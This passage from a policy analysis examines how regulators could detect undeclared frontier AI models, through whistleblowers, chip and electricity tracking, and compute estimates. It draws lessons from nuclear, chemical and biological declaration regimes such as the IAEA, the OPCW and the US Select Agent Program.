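Of the AI Office's three reporting tools, the one for whistleblowers seems best suited to reporting a missing notice. The European Commission says people who work with providers, including providers of general-purpose models, can use it to report any possible breach of the Act in confidence. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it is mainly for complaints about AI systems. Yicai reports that the third tool, for companies that build on general-purpose models, covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and cybersecurity. The duty to notify falls outside that range, in Article 52. Such a company could still report a provider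 for ignoring the safety duties in Article 55, and the AI Office could then check whether the provider had notified it.

EU notices are confidential, so an employee may know about a large internal model but not whether the company has declared it. This needn't matter much, because the employee can still report the model and the AI Office can check for a notice. If there is one, officials can close the case in minutes.

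The chance that someone reports an unregistered model increases with the number of people who know about it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent for a team of 50 and more than 99 percent for a team of 500. These figures are probably too high because they assume that employees decide independently, but employees share the same managers and the same fear of losing their jobs.

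*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide AI that rapidly improves itself, lists a similar point as a common objection: the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the importance of what they know. But a company that used AI for much of its research would need fewer people, so whistleblowing could be least reliable for the most advanced internal models.

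### If developers stop using GPUs

Nearly all the evidence about data centres depends on developers training models on GPUs (graphics processors) such as the H100, or on similar AI chips. Sales records for these chips are informative because few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If developers moved to photonic or neuromorphic machines made in other factories, investigators would have to find the new manufacturers and persuade them to share their records.

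The existing records already have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence from indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so more than half of that total may have left no public evidence.

Electricity use will remain a useful sign of training on any hardware, but a weaker one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10 megawatts today would need only about 1 megawatt in five years, even on the same kind of machine. A much more efficient design could reduce that further. New kinds of machines would presumably still need buildings, but perhaps with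 different equipment that analysts would have to learn to recognize. Many quantum computers, for example, need refrigeration close to absolute zero.

Of the ways to find unregistered models, staff reports and tests of model behaviour depend least on hardware. People can report a secret project whatever machines it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programmes to work even if developers spread training over many small clusters, which satellites would struggle to find. If developers switched to other types of processor, leaderboards and ancestry tests would still help investigators find and identify a released model, because its answers don't depend on the processor. Epoch AI would probably have to recalibrate its method for inferring compute from test scores.

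### How likely a large secret project is to be found

Most published estimates come from research on a possible agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. They assume far more inspection than any registration law provides, and they concern a government trying to hide a large project rather than a company that has failed to register a model.

The most specific numbers come from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. They find most existing chips in huge data centres and trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The group estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by one of the contributors.

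Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a similar figure in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. His team thinks that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. This figure comes from the same group, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

Finding 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips would not be enough to make a register complete, because about 300,000 would still be missing. If those performed like H100s, they could reach the American threshold in about eight days. Plan A is concerned with a much harder task, in which a secret project gains a decisive military advantage from its AI. It estimates that this would take the hidden chips more than a decade.

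The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. The chance of detection could still be well below 90 percent, because the estimate also depends on how likely a hidden project is to win. For example, a project with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, and a 15 percent chance of winning if it did, would have a 7.5 percent chance of doing both. A commenter on the group's blog pointed out that China might run a covert project without expecting to win, since the agreement would slow the Americans down anyway.

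Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and don't give a probability. They think investigators could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners weren't trying to hide them. If the owners were trying, investigators couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

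Spies and informants could improve the odds of finding an unregistered model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including interviews by international inspectors, as highly feasible within a year, but doesn't estimate how often they would succeed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists another common objection, that foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover a company's secret breakthrough. Such a discovery wouldn't necessarily help a regulator, since a foreign agency would have little reason to share it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI computing that don't depend on other countries' cooperation.

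A developer can keep a model secret without breaking the law. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Its developer wouldn't have to file it, because it wouldn't be offering a public service. Even if foreign analysts found the data centre, they might learn nothing about the model from China's register.

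These estimates are weak evidence about a private company that ignores New York's law or the EU's. Nobody would be inspecting its data centres, so in that respect it would be harder to catch than a country that had signed an agreement. But its investors, suppliers and employees could talk to a regulator without betraying their country.

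## Lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological declarations

For decades, governments have declared nuclear material, dangerous chemicals and biological laboratories to outside bodies. Inspectors check only some of these declarations. Their history is so far a better guide than the AI registers to what self-reporting misses and who tends to find the omissions.

### Accounting for nuclear material

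The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 191 countries. A country must report its nuclear material, provide the designs of its facilities and let inspectors verify both, as the IAEA explains in its 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

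The accounting resembles a shop's stock check. For each part of a plant, the operator regularly calculates:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and then measures 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone moved material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form).

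Small measurement errors matter at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors don't rely on the accounts alone.

Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which in its original form suspended most reporting and inspection. A country could therefore avoid most checks by stating, without verification, that it had little material. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about countries that keep the old version, as 15 still did at the end of 2024. EU law leaves a similar gap for AI developers that estimate their own training compute to be just below the threshold.

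### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings they had been inspecting. An Iraqi defector and American intelligence had helped them work out where to look.

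Iraq had put much of its effort into calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign governments paid more attention to exports of centrifuge parts. A regulator that looked for secret AI training only by tracking today's processors could make the same mistake.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of their safeguards agreements. Countries that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, related research, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. In a General Conference resolution, IAEA members describe the aim of safeguards as verifying the "correctness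 and completeness" of declarations. Ordinary accounting tests correctness much better than completeness, because undeclared material never enters the accounts.

At the end of 2024, 137 countries had an Additional Protocol in force. In a country without one, the IAEA can vouch only for declared material. Even with one, verifying that a declaration is complete takes a long time. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* notes that in its report for 2025 the IAEA reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 countries that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

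### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed a secret nuclear site near Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about the site. Inspectors visited the following February and found centrifuges and a much larger underground plant under construction.

Iran did not clearly breach its safeguards agreement by building Natanz in secret, because the rule it then followed normally required a country to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had breached the agreement in other ways, including by failing to report uranium it imported in 1991. A stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design information as soon as the government decides to build. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but has stopped applying it more than once, most recently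 in February 2021.

The EU's early notice for AI models resembles the stricter rule, while China's filing and Senator Warner's proposed registry are closer to the old one.

Some undeclared work came to light much later. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. It traced several open questions to its evaluations in 2019, the year after Israel announced that its agents had taken a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents.

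Iran also shows that declarations are of little use without access for inspectors. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stock would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA says it can't provide any information on where the uranium is now. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), inspectors had no access to any Iranian nuclear facility during the period covered by the IAEA's September report.

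Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the IAEA doesn't know. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported in November that the agency also didn't know whether the plant held nuclear material. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran hadn't let inspectors visit the plant or see its design.

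### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. They must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals in amounts above thresholds, which depend on how dangerous the chemicals are.

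| Type of chemical | Example | Declare above this yearly amount | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with almost no civilian use | Sarin | 100 grams, for a research or medical laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, with limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration limit |
| Schedule 3, common in industry | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
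| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Legislators could apply this idea to AI by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on certain kinds of data, such as biological data. Under a single threshold, 10^24 operations of training on virus genomes count the same as 10^24 operations of training on novels.

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit a plant about once every 20 years on average, though they went to the more dangerous plants more often.

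The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, which can cover undeclared sites. A government that demands one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. A power to inspect undeclared sites is therefore not enough if the governments that can use it have good reasons not to.

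### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. Other countries removed the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them. The OPCW certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people then claimed on social media that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

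The OPCW soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. At a research centre in Barzah, inspectors took a sample containing a chemical that could have formed when a Schedule 1 chemical broke down. Two years later, Syria still hadn't explained it adequately (Al-Bab, 2020). By October 2024, Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and the new authorities began to help the inspectors. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical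 weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

The inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They had found contradictions in it by taking samples and asking questions, but they found these weapons only after a cooperative government took over. In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014 were still open, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo.

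### Biological reports that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, and expanded them in 1991. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. A small UN office in Geneva collects them but doesn't verify them. In recent years, around 100 of the treaty's nearly 190 members have sent one.

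Some countries that send no declaration probably have little to report and few staff to prepare one. Others may be hiding something, and the office has no power to find out which ones are.

The Soviet Union's reports omitted its enormous secret germ weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that the visits would catch cheats.

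### Two American registers

The US Federal Select Agent Program is a stricter, national register. Organisations that hold listed germs or toxins, such as anthrax or ricin, must declare which ones they hold, who has access to them and how they keep them secure. McKernon and colleagues explain that officials confirm these details through inspections and carry out background checks on key people. Registration lasts up to three years, so the roughly 230 registered organisations must renew it regularly.

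The program has also missed things. In July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. International rules allow only two laboratories, neither of them at the NIH, to keep the virus.

In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and discovered an unlicensed private laboratory. Federal officials reported no listed germs or toxins there, so the laboratory may never have had to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. An AI laboratory that stays below the compute threshold may also have no duty to register, and it is less likely to be discovered through visible signs at the site.

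The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a much larger register with far fewer checks. From January 2024, most small US companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. It didn't routinely verify their answers, but it could in principle have looked for missing companies by checking each state's list of companies formed there. AI regulators can't do the same because they have no such list of models.

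Courts blocked the reporting duty several times, and many companies hadn't filed when the first ruling came in December 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. This cut the number of companies covered by more than 99 percent before anyone could learn how complete the original register would have been.

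Opponents had complained about the burden on small businesses and the loss of privacy. A register of a few dozen large AI developers would face less of this resistance. But a later administration could narrow it just as quickly if the law let officials grant exemptions.

### Who found the missing declarations

| What was missing | Who checked declarations | Who revealed it | How long it stayed hidden |
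|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | IAEA | A defector, intelligence agencies and inspectors with post-war powers | About ten years |
| Iran's Natanz site | IAEA | An exiled opposition group | About two years |
| Syrian bombs and rockets | OPCW | Inspectors, with help from a new government | More than 12 years |
| Soviet germ weapons programme | Nobody | A defector | More than ten years |
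| Smallpox vials | Select Agent Program | A scientist clearing out a storage room | Decades |

Routine inspections of declared sites didn't expose any of these five cases on their own. But these are all famous failures, so they don't include the cheating that inspections prevented. Inspections also make cheating harder. A government that can't safely divert uranium from a declared plant has to build a second, secret one, which involves more suppliers and staff who might reveal it. An AI developer whose declared data centres were under close inspection would likewise need to find chips elsewhere.

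Inspectors still mattered in the cases that outsiders revealed. The exiles could name Natanz, but the IAEA had to visit before anyone could be confident of what was there. A regulator needs a way to receive tips and the power to investigate them.

### Would an agency like the IAEA work for AI?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Belfield's more detailed proposal is for an International AI Agency that would begin by testing frontier models and agreeing on safeguards with governments. Later it would monitor whether countries followed these safeguards and try out inspections of data centres. Under the proposal, countries without certified regulation of frontier AI wouldn't be allowed to import advanced chips.

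Belfield's best argument is that few companies make the equipment used for AI. Dual-use goods under nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield also expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

Under this scheme, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One proposal is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor wouldn't see what it was computing.

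Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in June 2023 that the nuclear model wouldn't work for AI. There are certainly large differences. A stock check can show that 25 kg of uranium is missing, but it can't show that a thief has copied a model's weights, because the developer still has the original.

Uranium particles can also remain in a building for years after work there stops, but a finished training run leaves no comparable residue on the chips. The evidence is in computer logs, electricity bills, employees' memories and the model weights, and a company can delete the logs and move the weights.

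Computing capacity is the closest equivalent to a stock of uranium, because a data centre can perform only a limited number of operations in a year. But the accounting is much less precise. Even the plutonium plant's accounts were uncertain by only 1 percent, while the European Commission allows developers a 30 percent error in estimating training compute. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips performed 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors' estimate of that total were off by 30 percent, they could overlook 4.8 × 10^26 operations, enough to train four models above the American threshold.

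These differences seem decisive for copied, modified and small models, which no inspectorate could count the way it counts uranium. They matter less for the original training of a very large model, which still needs a site, a lot of power and skilled staff. Belfield accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. The proposal also relies on control of chips, so switching to a different kind of processor would weaken it.

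In one respect, AI is easier to regulate than the nuclear comparison suggests. A government can demand documents from a company on its own territory, fine it for refusing and, with a court's permission, search its offices. By contrast, the IAEA depends on Iran's cooperation to enter Iranian sites, and the OPCW can't make a challenge inspection until one government accuses another.

For private developers, the Select Agent Program therefore seems a better model than the IAEA. Under an AI version, inspectors could visit each registered developer every few years and require a list of the people with access to the weights of its most capable models. They could interview those people separately and ask which models they had worked on. This wouldn't work for a secret government project, because a domestic regulator is unlikely to get the same access to its own country's military. Other governments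 would again have to rely on defectors, spies and whatever inspections a treaty allowed.
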